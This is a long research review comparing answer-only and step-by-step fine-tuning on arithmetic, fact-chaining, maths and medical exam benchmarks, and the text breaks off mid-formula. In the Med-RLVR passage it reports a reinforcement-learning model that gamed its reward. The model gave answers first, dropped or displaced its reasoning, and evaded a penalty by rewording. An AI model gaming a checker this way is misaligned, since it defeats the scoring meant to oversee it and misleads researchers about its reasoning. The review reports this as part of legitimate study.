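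Accuracy on the digits improved in the order that the example of 47 × 86 suggests. Of the eight digits, the model learned the units, the tens and the leading digit first and the hundreds later, but it never learned the four in between. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a model multiplies a five-digit number by a single digit. The model learns the units digit and the leading digit first, because the units digit needs no carry and the leading digit consists only of a carry.

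Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured how much the score of each output digit moved, to see what the failed model's answers depended on. The middle digits of the output didn't respond properly to the earlier input digits that help determine them. The researchers also trained a probe, a linear formula that estimates a chosen quantity from a model's activations, to recover the column totals (42, 84 and 40 in the example above). The probe was much less accurate on the failed model than on a model of the same size that had learned to multiply.

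### Removing the written steps gradually

The successful model learned by a method from Deng, Choi and Shieber's *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). At first, the model trains on full solutions. For 47 × 86, the target is "282 + 3760 = 4042", where 282 is 47 × 6 and 3760 is 47 × 80. The method then removes tokens from the start of the working, a few at a time, as the model continues training on what is left. By the end, the target is just "4042", and the loss is identical to the answer-only loss.

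Deng and colleagues used the method on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, with 808,000 problems of each size. These are the shares of products it got completely right:

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps removed gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Steps kept and written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models in the first two rows have the same architecture, and both answer immediately. So weights that can multiply without a chain of thought exist, but direct training on answers didn't find them.

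The answer-only model in Bai and colleagues' experiment got just 1% of products right even on its own training problems, so it hadn't simply memorised them and then failed to generalise. The same two-layer network could have achieved a far lower answer-only loss with different weights, but gradient descent got stuck before reaching them. Parity illustrates the same search problem, though in this task the model learns some of the digits easily.

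In the successful model, the first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the products at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer collects those each column needs. Bai and colleagues then trained a two-layer model without showing it a written chain. They kept the answer-only target but added a second loss for predicting each column total from the activations, and the model got 99% of multiplications right. This isn't training on answers alone, because the column totals are intermediate results.

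Gradual removal is sensitive to small changes in training. In Deng and colleagues' tests with seven-digit numbers, deleting 8 tokens per pass over the data worked, but deleting 16 failed. Deleting from the end of the working instead of the start was much worse. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random seed, but one succeeded and the other failed. The method helped less on GSM8K word problems. Mistral 7B scored 38% after training on answers only, 51% after gradual removal and 68% when it wrote its steps. For Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, the figures were 28%, 31% and 74%.

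### Multiplication learned from answers after all

Answer-only training can teach multiplication. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a model with 4.8 million parameters that learned to multiply four-digit numbers without any written steps. It got 89% of products right with spaces between the digits and 1% without them. The spaces may help because each one gives the model another position to compute in. The spaced model represents the carry into each column as an angle on a ring, and swapping in activations from a different problem showed that it uses this carry to produce its answer.

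Deng and colleagues cite two earlier successes at training models to multiply. MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters, correctly answered 95% of four-digit and 90% of five-digit multiplication problems without writing out intermediate steps. Another team taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits. Both training sets mixed short problems with long ones, which lets a model learn the easy columns before it needs them in a longer calculation.

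*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of learning long multiplication to the way the problem is usually written. When the products are laid out in a grid, each cell depends only on its neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. But the grid already contains part of the procedure, because someone has worked out which digits belong together. Ordinary questions in a fine-tuning set rarely include this kind of structure.

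### Chains of facts and very long training

The strongest evidence that answers can be enough comes from questions that link facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on about 40,000 invented facts and on two-step questions such as "When was Barack's wife born?", with no reasoning steps before the answer. After 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data but had never answered more than 9.2% of new two-step questions correctly. After about 50 times as many training steps, its accuracy on new questions was almost perfect, a late jump from memorising to generalising that researchers call grokking.

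Wang and colleagues explain this by comparing how much the model has to store. Suppose training includes nine two-step questions for every fact. A model that memorises everything stores ten items per fact. A model that looks up one fact and then the next stores at most two copies of each, one in its lower layers for the first step and one in its upper layers for the second. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training also includes weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards zero and in the long run favours the solution that stores less. With 18 questions per fact, the model generalised almost as fast as it fitted the training data.

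Yao and colleagues trained models on questions about 500 people and 20 relations, such as "teacher of" and "instructor of". For two-step questions, 20,000 training examples were enough, but three-step questions took 200,000 and four-step questions took 2 million. With 1 million four-step examples, accuracy was only 6.3%. They attributed this increase to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two steps, 20,000 examples were enough for four-step questions too. Teaching two-step questions first, then three-step, then four-step, reduced the number of four-step examples needed from 2 million to 100,000.

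These models do carry out the steps. Yao and colleagues replaced the activations that represented the first person in a chain with those from another question, which affected the answer mainly in the first layer. Replacing the activations for later people in the chain affected the answer in successively deeper layers.

Both experiments gave the models every fact as a separate training text, so the models could learn each step on its own. An answer key for word problems or patient cases usually doesn't include such texts. Both experiments also trained the models for a long time, whereas Dziri and colleagues' main fine-tuning runs lasted between 4 and 14 passes over the data.

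Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of the facts, which the model saw individually in training but never as part of a two-step question. Even the models that grokked couldn't combine these facts after 2 million training steps. The model stores a second copy of a fact in its upper layers only if training has used that fact as a second step, so it can't look up a set-aside fact there when a question needs it. Comparing two people's ages did transfer to the set-aside facts, because the model looks up both ages at the same time in the same layers.

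Later studies found the weakness in the same place. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models can handle unfamiliar first steps but fail when the second step is outside the training distribution. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues used more natural text and tried nine ways of adding examples that combine facts. The models learned to answer new questions about people who had appeared in such examples, but never about people who hadn't, even though they recalled single facts with 97% accuracy.

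Training can close the gap in small models. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes GPT-2-like models that combined set-aside facts after training also presented those facts in the second-step position. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, since such training should store the facts where the model retrieves them for the second step.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in arithmetic. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, they trained GPT-2 from scratch on multi-step problems without written steps. The model did well in-distribution and out-of-distribution when all the problems followed a fixed pattern, but when the pattern varied, it overfitted to one version and failed to generalise further.

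### Telling a shortcut from a low score

A model may score low on harder problems because it learned a shortcut, but also because it has too few layers, lacks facts, gives its answer in the wrong format, or carries out a sound procedure imprecisely. The last reason applies to the multiplication model with spaced digits, which got 11% of products wrong. Almost all of its errors were digits off by one, which is what small mistakes in a carry would produce. The rule-first puzzles show that a model can also score high while using a shortcut.

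To get better evidence, researchers can start with a specific rule they suspect the model is using and test it on questions where that rule and the real procedure give different answers. For example, in the version of the pens problem with 3 broken pens, copying gives 3 instead of 9. If a model consistently makes this kind of mistake across many such questions, it is probably copying. If it gives 7 or 10, it has failed for some other reason, which researchers can't identify from the wrong answer alone. They can also remove the suspected feature from the data, as Zhang and colleagues did with the number of rules, and see whether accuracy falls.

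Researchers with access to the model's weights can test whether the answer depends on everything it should. A probe can show that an intermediate result is present, but the model might not use it, and a linear probe can miss a result stored in a more complicated form. Swapping activations between questions gives stronger evidence. If inserting the carry from another problem changes the output digit as it would in long multiplication, the model is using that carry.

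By these standards, Zhang and colleagues proved that their model used a particular shortcut. Bai and colleagues showed that theirs lacked part of the procedure, but did not identify the rule it used for the middle digits. Dziri and colleagues' evidence is mostly correlational. When researchers blame shortcuts for a fine-tuned model's weak results on medical questions, their explanation is a hypothesis until someone runs tests like these on that model.

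## What happens in mathematics when the written steps are removed?

Accuracy usually falls, especially on problems that need several steps or come from a different source than the training data. The steps can matter much less on new problems similar to the training ones. In one comparison, three models with 7 billion parameters did about as well on such problems after training on bare answers as after training on worked solutions. Some of the drop may have little to do with what the model learned, because a model trained on bare answers stops writing out its work at test time.

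### The same problems with shorter targets

Cobbe and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment on GSM8K in 2021. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters on worked solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained a model of the same size to give the answer directly, it solved 5.2%.

Both scores are very low by current standards, and some of the 15-point gap may come from the use of a calculator. The worked solutions contained calculator annotations, and when the model wrote an expression such as 4 × 2 in the right format, a calculator filled in the result. A model that goes straight to the answer never writes such an expression, so it doesn't get this help.

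In 2026, Chen and colleagues made the same comparison with far more data. They used GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K with 385,620 training problems and steps written as short equations, such as 600 × 30 / 100 = 180. They tested GPT-2 and then Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a much newer model with about ten times as many parameters.

| Training target | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 18.7% | 32.98% |
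| Answer only, with six latent states before it | 18.3% | 33.81% |
| Written steps and answer | 43.1% | 60.20% |

Each score is the model's best during training, so all of them are slightly inflated. Chen and colleagues don't state whether they scored the Llama models on the validation or test problems, but both sets come from the same source as the training data, so the comparison is in-distribution either way. The Llama model's 27-point gap shows that hundreds of thousands of question–answer pairs didn't make up for the missing steps, even on familiar kinds of problem.

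### Extra computation without extra guidance

The middle row of the table tests whether the answer-only models failed only because they had too little sequential computation. A latent state is a vector that a model produces in one forward pass and reads back in the next, in place of a written token. Six latent states give the model extra passes that can build on one another. The training data doesn't specify what these states should contain, so the only training signal still comes from the answer. If too little depth were the whole problem, the extra passes should have helped, but the GPT-2 model did slightly worse with them and the Llama model gained less than one percentage point.

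Chen and colleagues looked for the reason in the GPT-2 model by measuring how much of the training signal reached each latent state. Writing hₜ for the state at position t, they computed

G(t) = ‖∂L_answer / ∂hₜ‖

which is how steeply the loss changes when that state changes slightly. G(t) was large at the first position and much smaller at the other five, so training did little to shape the later states. The validation loss fell early in training, while the early states still received strong gradients, and then levelled off and rose.

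They conclude that the model uses the first positions as a shortcut and never learns to spread the calculation over all six. The gradients alone don't prove this, because they would also be small at the later positions if something else kept the model from using its later states.

One attempt to fix the problem added a second loss, which trained an auxiliary network to reconstruct each written step from the matching latent state. Accuracy stayed at 18.2%, probably because nothing forced the model to use the reconstructed content to reach its answer.

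GPT-2 did much better, reaching 31.2% with six latent states, when Chen and colleagues introduced those states gradually. Their method resembles Deng and colleagues' gradual removal of steps, except that a latent state replaces each step removed. When they kept the gradual schedule but left the written steps out of the target, accuracy peaked at 18.7%. The improvement therefore came from the written steps, not the gradual schedule. Accuracy also reached only 24.7% when they didn't reset the optimiser (the part of the training program that keeps a running record of past gradients) at each stage.

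They also tried ProntoQA, a set of logic questions that each require a chain of deductions. Answer-only training reached 78.6%, with or without latent states, and training on written steps reached only 80.8%. Gradually replacing the steps with latent states reached 97.4%. Seeing the steps in training therefore helped the model a great deal when latent states gradually replaced them, but hardly at all when the model was trained in the usual way to write them out.

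### Correct steps and wrong answers

The opposite experiment is to keep the steps and make the final answers wrong. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, write many solutions to each training problem. They sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right and fine-tuned smaller models on one group or the other. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on correct solutions written by people. The table gives the highest accuracy in each setting and the untuned model's score when its prompt contained four worked examples.

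| Training data | GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | MATH, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (four examples in the prompt) | 25% | 39% | 17% |
| Human solutions, all correct | 29% | 39% | 17% |
| Model solutions, all with wrong answers | 40% | 59% | 19% |
| Model solutions, all with right answers | 38% | 58% | 23% |

On GSM8K, training on solutions with wrong answers worked as well as training on solutions with right ones, and much better than training on human solutions. Each training set had only 594 problems. The result was weaker on MATH. Averaged over all runs, Gemma 2 2B scored higher after training on solutions with wrong answers (16%) than after training on human solutions (14%), but Llama 3.1 8B scored lower (15% versus 17%). Qwen2.5 1.5B, which solved 53% of the MATH problems before fine-tuning, gained little from any of the data.

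Several models improved even though the final answer was wrong in every training example, so they must have learned from the text before it. A solution with a wrong answer can still be useful. In one problem, a student must choose four of six courses, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. Gemma correctly split the problem into three cases: both mathematics courses, only algebra, and only geometry. But it counted six possibilities instead of three in each of the last two cases, and got 15 instead of 9. Another of its solutions got 9 by counting the first case three times and leaving out the other two. A filter that checks only final answers would keep the second solution and discard the first.

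Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and judged that six had only minor problems. Four of the ten they read with right answers contained faulty reasoning. These samples are tiny, but they suggest why the two groups could be about equally good for training.

The content of the steps still matters. When the researchers asked Gemma for completely flawed solutions, it produced some with invented formulas, such as multiplying a ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of the number of lemons. After training only on the flawed solutions, Gemma 2 2B scored 8% on MATH. Before training, it had scored 12% with no examples in the prompt. When half the training solutions were flawed and half had correct answers, it scored 14%.

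Correct answers also mattered more on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, so one wrong operation usually ruins the result. Gemma 2 2B scored 36% after fine-tuning on solutions with right answers and 16% after fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers. The untuned model scored 6% with four examples in its prompt.

Part of the advantage over human solutions comes from wording. Text written by Gemma 27B was easier for the small models to predict from the start. When Chandra and colleagues had Gemma 27B reword the human solutions without changing the mathematics, the best MATH score of Gemma 2 9B rose from 30% to 37%. Their results therefore show that a model can learn more from mostly sound steps, in a style close to its own, than from a correct final answer, but they don't show that wrong solutions are better for training than correct ones.

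### Problems from another source

The experiments so far tested models on the kinds of problems they had trained on. Ali and Hossain (2026), in *MathShikkha*, also tested for transfer. They fine-tuned three models with 7 billion parameters and one with 4 billion on 1,030 mathematics problems in Bangla. They trained one version of each model on the answers alone and the other on Bangla solutions written by GPT-5.4, followed by the same answers. Both versions used the same problems, prompt masking and scoring.

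The in-distribution test had 291 problems from the same collection. The out-of-distribution test had about 430 word problems from Bangladeshi school textbooks. Ali and Hossain checked these problems for overlap with the training set, including problems that differed only in their numbers, and found none.

| Model | Same source: untuned | Answers | Steps | Textbooks: untuned | Answers | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
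| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37% | 49% | 47% | 69% | 47% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 28% | 47% | 44% | 59% | 38% | 66% |
| Mathstral 7B | 6% | 49% | 44% | 26% | 26% | 50% |
| GanitLLM 4B | 12% | 30% | 48% | 67% | 45% | 72% |

Answer-only training raised every model's score on problems from the same source as the training data. For the three larger models, these scores did not differ significantly from those after training on steps. But on the textbook problems, three of the four models scored more than 20 points lower after answer-only training than before it.

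The models trained on steps scored 20 to 28 points higher on the textbook problems than those trained only on answers, and the gap grew with the number of steps a problem needed. For Qwen2.5-Math, the gap was 16 points on one-step problems (72% against 57%) and 37 points on three-step problems (62% against 26%). It was even wider on four-step problems, but there were only 12 of them.

The same pattern appears on longer problems outside mathematics. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on three-step operations on strings of symbols. The model then solved 79% of nine-step problems if it had learned to write the steps and 5% if it hadn't.

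The textbook results are stronger evidence that answer-only training does harm than that step-by-step training improves reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math scored about the same after training on steps as it had before, so the steps mainly preserved an ability it already had. Mathstral gained 24 points, but part of that gain could have come from practice at mathematics in Bangla rather than from better reasoning.

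Ali and Hossain's study of the written reasoning supports this caution. They scored samples of the models' solutions by hand, with an outside expert settling disagreements, and found no significant improvement in the logic or arithmetic after step-by-step training. The clearest change was in language, from 99% of replies in English before fine-tuning to 92% in Bangla afterwards.

### Where bare answers do as well or better

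Training on worked solutions doesn't always produce higher scores than training on answers alone. When Ali and Hossain repeated the in-distribution comparison for Qwen2.5-Math with a different random seed, the answer-only version scored 52% and the version trained on steps scored 41%. The choice of test questions can't explain a difference that large, but the first seed gave a difference of only two points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

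Written steps give a model more chances to make a mistake, and an early mistake can make every later step wrong. On familiar problems, a direct guess based on patterns in the training set may be more reliable than a long solution that contains an error. Ali and Hossain suggest instead that the stronger models already carry out the reasoning internally. Both explanations fit their accuracy figures, but the sharp drop on three-step textbook problems makes it unlikely that the models had learned a general procedure for working out answers internally.

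Addition may be another exception for very small models. A chain that spells out column addition requires the model to pick the right pair of digits at every step. A model with a few hundred million parameters can get each single-digit sum right and still pick the wrong digits when the numbers are longer than those it trained on. Training on bare answers can then generalise better than training on written steps. The evidence is thin and comes from models far smaller than those people normally fine-tune, but it suggests that steps help only if the model can follow them reliably.

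### What the model learned and what it writes

All these comparisons of answer-only and step-by-step training change both what the model learns and how much it writes at test time. In the Bangla experiment, Qwen2.5-Math wrote about 23 tokens per problem after answer-only training and 383 after training on steps. For the DeepSeek model, the averages were 7 and 373. The models trained on steps therefore had far more sequential computation available. A low score after answer-only training could mean that the training failed to teach the procedure, that it damaged an existing ability, or only that the model no longer writes down the work it could still do.

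Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, show how large the effect of writing can be. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a base model, on just ten examples chosen to match each benchmark, going over them 20 times. These are its average scores across five mathematics benchmarks:

| Ten training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 37.8% |
| Final answers only | 8.3% |
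| Steps and correct answers | 64.0% |
| Steps and incorrect answers | 62.6% |
| Steps in a scrambled order | 52.4% |

On GSM8K, the ten bare answers cut accuracy from 59.4% to 2.6%. Ten examples are almost certainly too few to erase a model's knowledge of arithmetic or to teach it much mathematics. More likely, they changed what the model writes. After seeing ten bare answers, it stopped working through problems, and after seeing ten worked solutions, it worked through them more consistently. Yang and colleagues also found no further improvement when they increased the number of worked solutions from 10 to 2,500 per subset of the data, which fits this explanation.

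To separate what a model has learned from how much it writes, researchers have to compare models that write the same amount. One way is to get the answer-only model to write its steps again, such as by putting worked examples in the prompt or starting its reply with a first step, and then compare it with the original model under the same prompt. If the fine-tuned model matches the original, it kept the ability and training changed only its tendency to write steps. If it writes steps but makes more mistakes in them, training damaged more than that tendency. If it still gives only an answer, the test is inconclusive.

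Another way to compare the two models is to make both answer without written steps. Simply erasing the chain, as He and colleagues did with reasoning models, would be unfair to a model that has never practised answering directly. Gradual training is fairer because the model learns with the steps but also practises answering without them.

Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 results allow a rough estimate of how much of the benefit comes from training on written steps and how much from writing them out during testing. With six latent states and no written steps in the target, the model scored 18.3%. With written steps in training but latent states in their place at the end, it scored 31.2%, and with written steps in both training and testing, it scored 43.1%. About 13 points of the 25-point gap therefore come from training on the steps, and about 12 from writing them out.

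In the same calculation on Deng and colleagues' GSM8K scores, the split varies widely between models. Without written steps, Mistral 7B kept 13 points of a 30-point advantage, and Phi-3 kept only 3 of 46. Phi-3's ability seems to have depended almost entirely on writing out the steps.

A further control gives the answer-only model as many extra passes as written steps would provide, but no examples of what to compute in them. Chen and colleagues' experiment was only a partial version of this control, because it used six latent states, far fewer than the tokens in most written solutions. Those states added almost nothing. Extra computation helps only if the model has learned to use it, either from earlier training or from the steps in its fine-tuning data.

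The calculations for GPT-2, Mistral and Phi-3 all use in-distribution tests, so they can't explain the losses on the Bangla textbook problems. To explain those losses, researchers would need to prompt the answer-only models to write out solutions to the same problems, then compare their accuracy with the untuned models' accuracy. If accuracy fully recovered, most of the 20-point losses would have come from the models no longer writing out their steps, which a different prompt could reverse.

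## What do medical examination benchmarks show?

Fine-tuning a model on exam questions and their answer letters mainly improves its scores on other questions from the same exams, and even that gain can be small. Reinforcement learning on the same letters also raises scores on other medical exams. In the most direct comparison, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored about 8 points higher than the fine-tuned model on a second exam. The reason for this lead is much less certain, because only one of the two models could write out its reasoning at test time. On multiple-choice exams, a model can also gain points by guessing well rather than diagnosing correctly.

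### The same letters, two training methods

For *Med-RLVR*, published in February 2025, researchers at Microsoft trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, on the same 10,178 MedQA questions for ten passes. One copy learned by SFT to give the answer immediately, and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a reply in the wrong format.

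In a typical question, a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has had burning on urination for a day, but no fever or back tenderness. The model must choose among five antibiotics and "None of the above", and the training label is just "E", for nitrofurantoin. The questions come from the original MedQA, which has more options than the popular four-option version.

The two copies did about equally well on the 1,273 MedQA test questions. On the 818 questions of MMLU-Pro Health, the copy trained by reinforcement learning was ahead by about 8 points, or roughly 65 questions. Chance differences in which questions were included would typically shift the gap by only two or three points on a test of that size. The researchers tried three learning rates for SFT, so careless tuning is an unlikely explanation. But their error bars come from resampling, which doesn't measure how much a second training run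 would differ. That difference can be large, as in the Bangla experiment on mathematics.

### What the 8 points could consist of

*Med-RLVR* attributes the gap to the fine-tuned model, which it describes as probably relying on shortcuts and spurious correlations. The researchers didn't look for a specific shortcut, and there are other ways to get the same gap. It helps to split it up:

gap = gain from reinforcement learning + gain from writing steps − gain from SFT

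The gain from writing steps is how much the untrained model's score improves when it reasons before answering. The gain from reinforcement learning is the improvement over the untrained model when it writes steps, and the gain from SFT is the improvement over the untrained model when it answers directly. If SFT made the model worse on the second exam, its gain is negative, which widens the gap.

*Med-RLVR* charts the untrained model's accuracy with and without steps but gives no numbers, so the best estimates come from similar models. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) tested the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B on four medical benchmarks, including MedQA and MMLU-Pro Health. Asking for a chain of thought raised its average from 29.6% to 32.7%. In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that a chain-of-thought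 prompt raised the score of the instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters from 61.5% to 64.5% on MedQA and from 61.2% to 62.2% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro.

Writing out steps without further training therefore seems to add 1 to 3 points on these exams. At least 5 of the 8 points would then be due to reinforcement learning and any damage done by SFT. The estimate of 1 to 3 points may be too low, because instruction-tuned models often write some reasoning without being asked, which would raise their "direct" scores.

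Some of the remaining points may depend on the answer letters more than on medicine. The MedQA questions printed in *Med-RLVR* have options up to E or F, while most MMLU-Pro questions go up to J. A model that has practised only the early letters, ten times over, may rarely choose G, H, I or J, whereas one that first writes the name of a drug can then find the matching letter. Counting the fine-tuned model's errors by letter would test this.

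The experiment also lacks two useful controls. A model fine-tuned on written steps would have shown whether reinforcement learning was necessary, and a model rewarded for answering without steps would have shown whether the reward helps on its own.

### Giving the answer first

At first, the model trained by reinforcement learning gave short replies in the wrong format. As training continued, it learned the format, became wordy, and then settled into shorter, clearer reasoning.

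Next, the reasoning almost disappeared. For a patient with itchy, watery eyes, the model wrote one sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment, then gave the letter B. The scoring program checked only the format and the letter, so a correct reply like this earned full marks. Later the model wrote its steps before the section reserved for them, and finally it moved them back inside, though some replies still revealed the answer at the start. When the researchers penalised this, the model revealed the answer early in other wordings. They saw similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters.

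Reasoning that follows an answer can't have helped to produce it, so on those questions the model was answering in much the same way as the fine-tuned one. *Med-RLVR* doesn't report accuracy separately for each kind of reply, so it doesn't show whether the 8-point lead came from the questions where the steps came first.

The reasoning steps were sometimes also poor. In an example from the end of training, the model chose clopidogrel, an antiplatelet drug, for a man with chest pain. One reason it gave was his ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) of 58%, which is normal and does not support using the drug. The researchers never saw the model check its own work, and its reasoning chains were much shorter than those in mathematics. They suggest that multiple-choice medical questions may require less reasoning.

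### Letters, short replies and long chains

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) made a more detailed comparison in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions from MedQA and from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams. One version learned to give only the correct option. The other three learned from text written by GPT-4o, which was either a reply with no chain of thought, a short chain, or a long chain in which GPT-4o had kept revising its approach until it reached the right answer. After training, these three models wrote an average of 82, 281 and 712 tokens per question, respectively.

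The tests included PubMedQA, which has yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, and the genetics and molecular biology questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

| Training | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MMLU-Pro medical | GPQA medical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 56.0% | 75.2% | 58.2% | 44.1% | 58.4% |
| Correct option only | 60.0% | 55.5% | 74.1% | 54.3% | 46.9% | 58.2% |
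| Reply without a chain | 65.2% | 58.1% | 75.4% | 58.5% | 48.7% | 61.2% |
| Short chain | 66.6% | 59.2% | 75.4% | 57.0% | 46.7% | 61.0% |
| Long chain | 69.0% | 57.9% | 77.7% | 59.4% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| Reply without a chain, then reinforcement learning | 66.4% | 58.6% | 76.3% | 60.1% | 49.8% | 62.2% |
| Short chain, then reinforcement learning | 68.7% | 58.4% | 77.5% | 60.2% | 53.1% | 63.6% |
| Long chain, then reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 60.4% | 79.2% | 63.1% | 57.5% | 66.6% |

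Training on the correct option alone barely changed the average score. It raised the MedQA score by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance, and lowered the score on the medical part of MMLU-Pro by 3.9 points. The best model in the table beat the option-only model by 8.8 points on MMLU-Pro, close to the gap in *Med-RLVR*. Nearly half of those 8.8 points came from the option-only model getting worse. SFT may have hurt Qwen2.5-3B in a similar way, although the two experiments used different models and training data.

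Replies without a chain scored 3 points higher than the bare option. Short chains did no better on average than those replies, and long chains did about 2 points better, so scores didn't rise steadily with the length of the chain.

That jump doesn't isolate the effect of written steps. Chen, Cai and colleagues turned most of the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones for the versions trained on GPT-4o's text, so the questions changed along with the targets. GPT-4o's replies can contain medical facts that an answer letter doesn't, and 82 tokens leave room for a sentence or two of reasoning. The long-chain recipe also included 5,000 non-medical questions from MMLU-Pro, which makes MMLU-Pro a weaker test of transfer.

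Reinforcement learning added 1.1 points to the model without a chain, 2.6 to the short-chain model and 3.6 to the long-chain model. A model that already writes at length seems to benefit more from the reward. The long-chain model already had the best average before reinforcement learning, so SFT on full reasoning can improve results on these exams even though SFT on answer letters alone doesn't.

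### Reinforcement learning from letters alone

Liu, Wang and colleagues built AlphaMed by training Llama 3.1 Instruct models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on roughly 19,000 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. The training data included answer letters but no written steps. A reply earned 1 point if it ended with the right letter in a box, and nothing otherwise. They tested the models on six benchmarks, four of which were out-of-distribution, including MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level questions.

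| Benchmark | 8B untuned | 8B AlphaMed | 70B untuned | 70B AlphaMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (in-distribution) | 58.7% | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.5% |
| MedMCQA (in-distribution) | 56.2% | 64.5% | 72.5% | 75.1% |
| PubMedQA | 75.2% | 80.4% | 78.5% | 80.9% |
| MMLU-Pro medical | 58.7% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 79.6% |
| GPQA medical | 42.7% | 58.4% | 55.7% | 77.5% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0% | 22.1% | 21.3% | 32.6% |

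Both models improved on every test. The largest out-of-distribution gains were on GPQA, where Llama had more room to improve than on any other test except MedXpertQA. The labels alone therefore can't explain why answer-only fine-tuning fails to transfer, since the same kind of label produced broad gains when the model wrote its own reasoning.

AlphaMed is weaker evidence about where the reasoning came from. The study describes step-by-step reasoning as emerging spontaneously, but it started with instruction-tuned models, which can already reason in steps when asked. Before training the 8B model, the researchers had it reason this way to sort the training questions by difficulty. In a pilot, training on 1,200 questions raised MedQA scores by up to 15.5 points. That few answer letters can't convey much medical knowledge, so a good part of the gain probably came from making better use of knowledge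 Llama already had.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a model only on the easiest questions, those the untuned model had answered correctly in all five attempts. This model still beat the 8B version of HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedXpertQA. They concluded that high scores on current benchmarks may not reflect real reasoning ability.

Their study has no model fine-tuned on the answer letters, so it can't replace the comparison in *Med-RLVR*. It includes m1, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. That model scored 65.9% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro and 19.8% on MedXpertQA, only slightly below the smaller AlphaMed model. This further suggests that SFT can work well for these exams when its targets include the reasoning steps.

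### Harder tests and newer models

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan et al., 2026), a survey that tested many open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters under the same conditions, confirms AlphaMed's gains. AlphaMed's 8B model scored 23.0% on MedXpertQA, against 12.9% for the Llama model it started from, and 66.3% against 54.2% on MMLU-Pro. But on JMED, a set of clinical cases in Chinese, accuracy fell from 42.5% to 29.4%. Several other medical models built on Llama also lost accuracy on JMED, including some trained on written steps, and the survey points to their mostly English training data as an explanation.

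Choosing a better starting model could matter more than medical training. Qwen3-8B, with no medical fine-tuning, averaged 66.0% across the survey's eight benchmarks, while the best medical model averaged 61.3%. But on MedXpertQA, AlphaMed scored higher than Qwen3-8B, which scored 18.2%.

Work on larger models has mostly combined several kinds of training. In *Scaling is Not All You Need*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, which came close to GPT-4o on MedXpertQA and beat open models of up to 671 billion parameters. These results show that a medium-sized model can do well on a hard medical exam, but they don't separate the effect of training on written reasoning from that of reinforcement learning.

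Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a gain on MedXpertQA either. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) describes medical training for Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model that already reasons before answering. One version, trained by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, improved on five of six medical benchmarks but lost 0.9 points on the text questions of MedXpertQA. Another version, which combined the skills of several specialist models, improved on all six. AlphaMed's large gains with an older Llama model may be harder to repeat when the starting model already reasons well.

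Exam scores also overstate how well models handle real patient records. Ren, Fan and colleagues built a test from 1,000 hospital admissions, where models must fill in missing medication or choose the right procedures from eight options. GPT-5 did best with 64.1%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 61.3%. Both date from 2025, and newer models probably do better. AlphaMed's 8B model scored 37.1%, up from 28.5% for Llama, so some of its improvement carried over. The m1 model had gained nearly 14 points on MedQA but did slightly worse than its starting model on the hospital records.

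### What the options give away

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among m remaining options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/m

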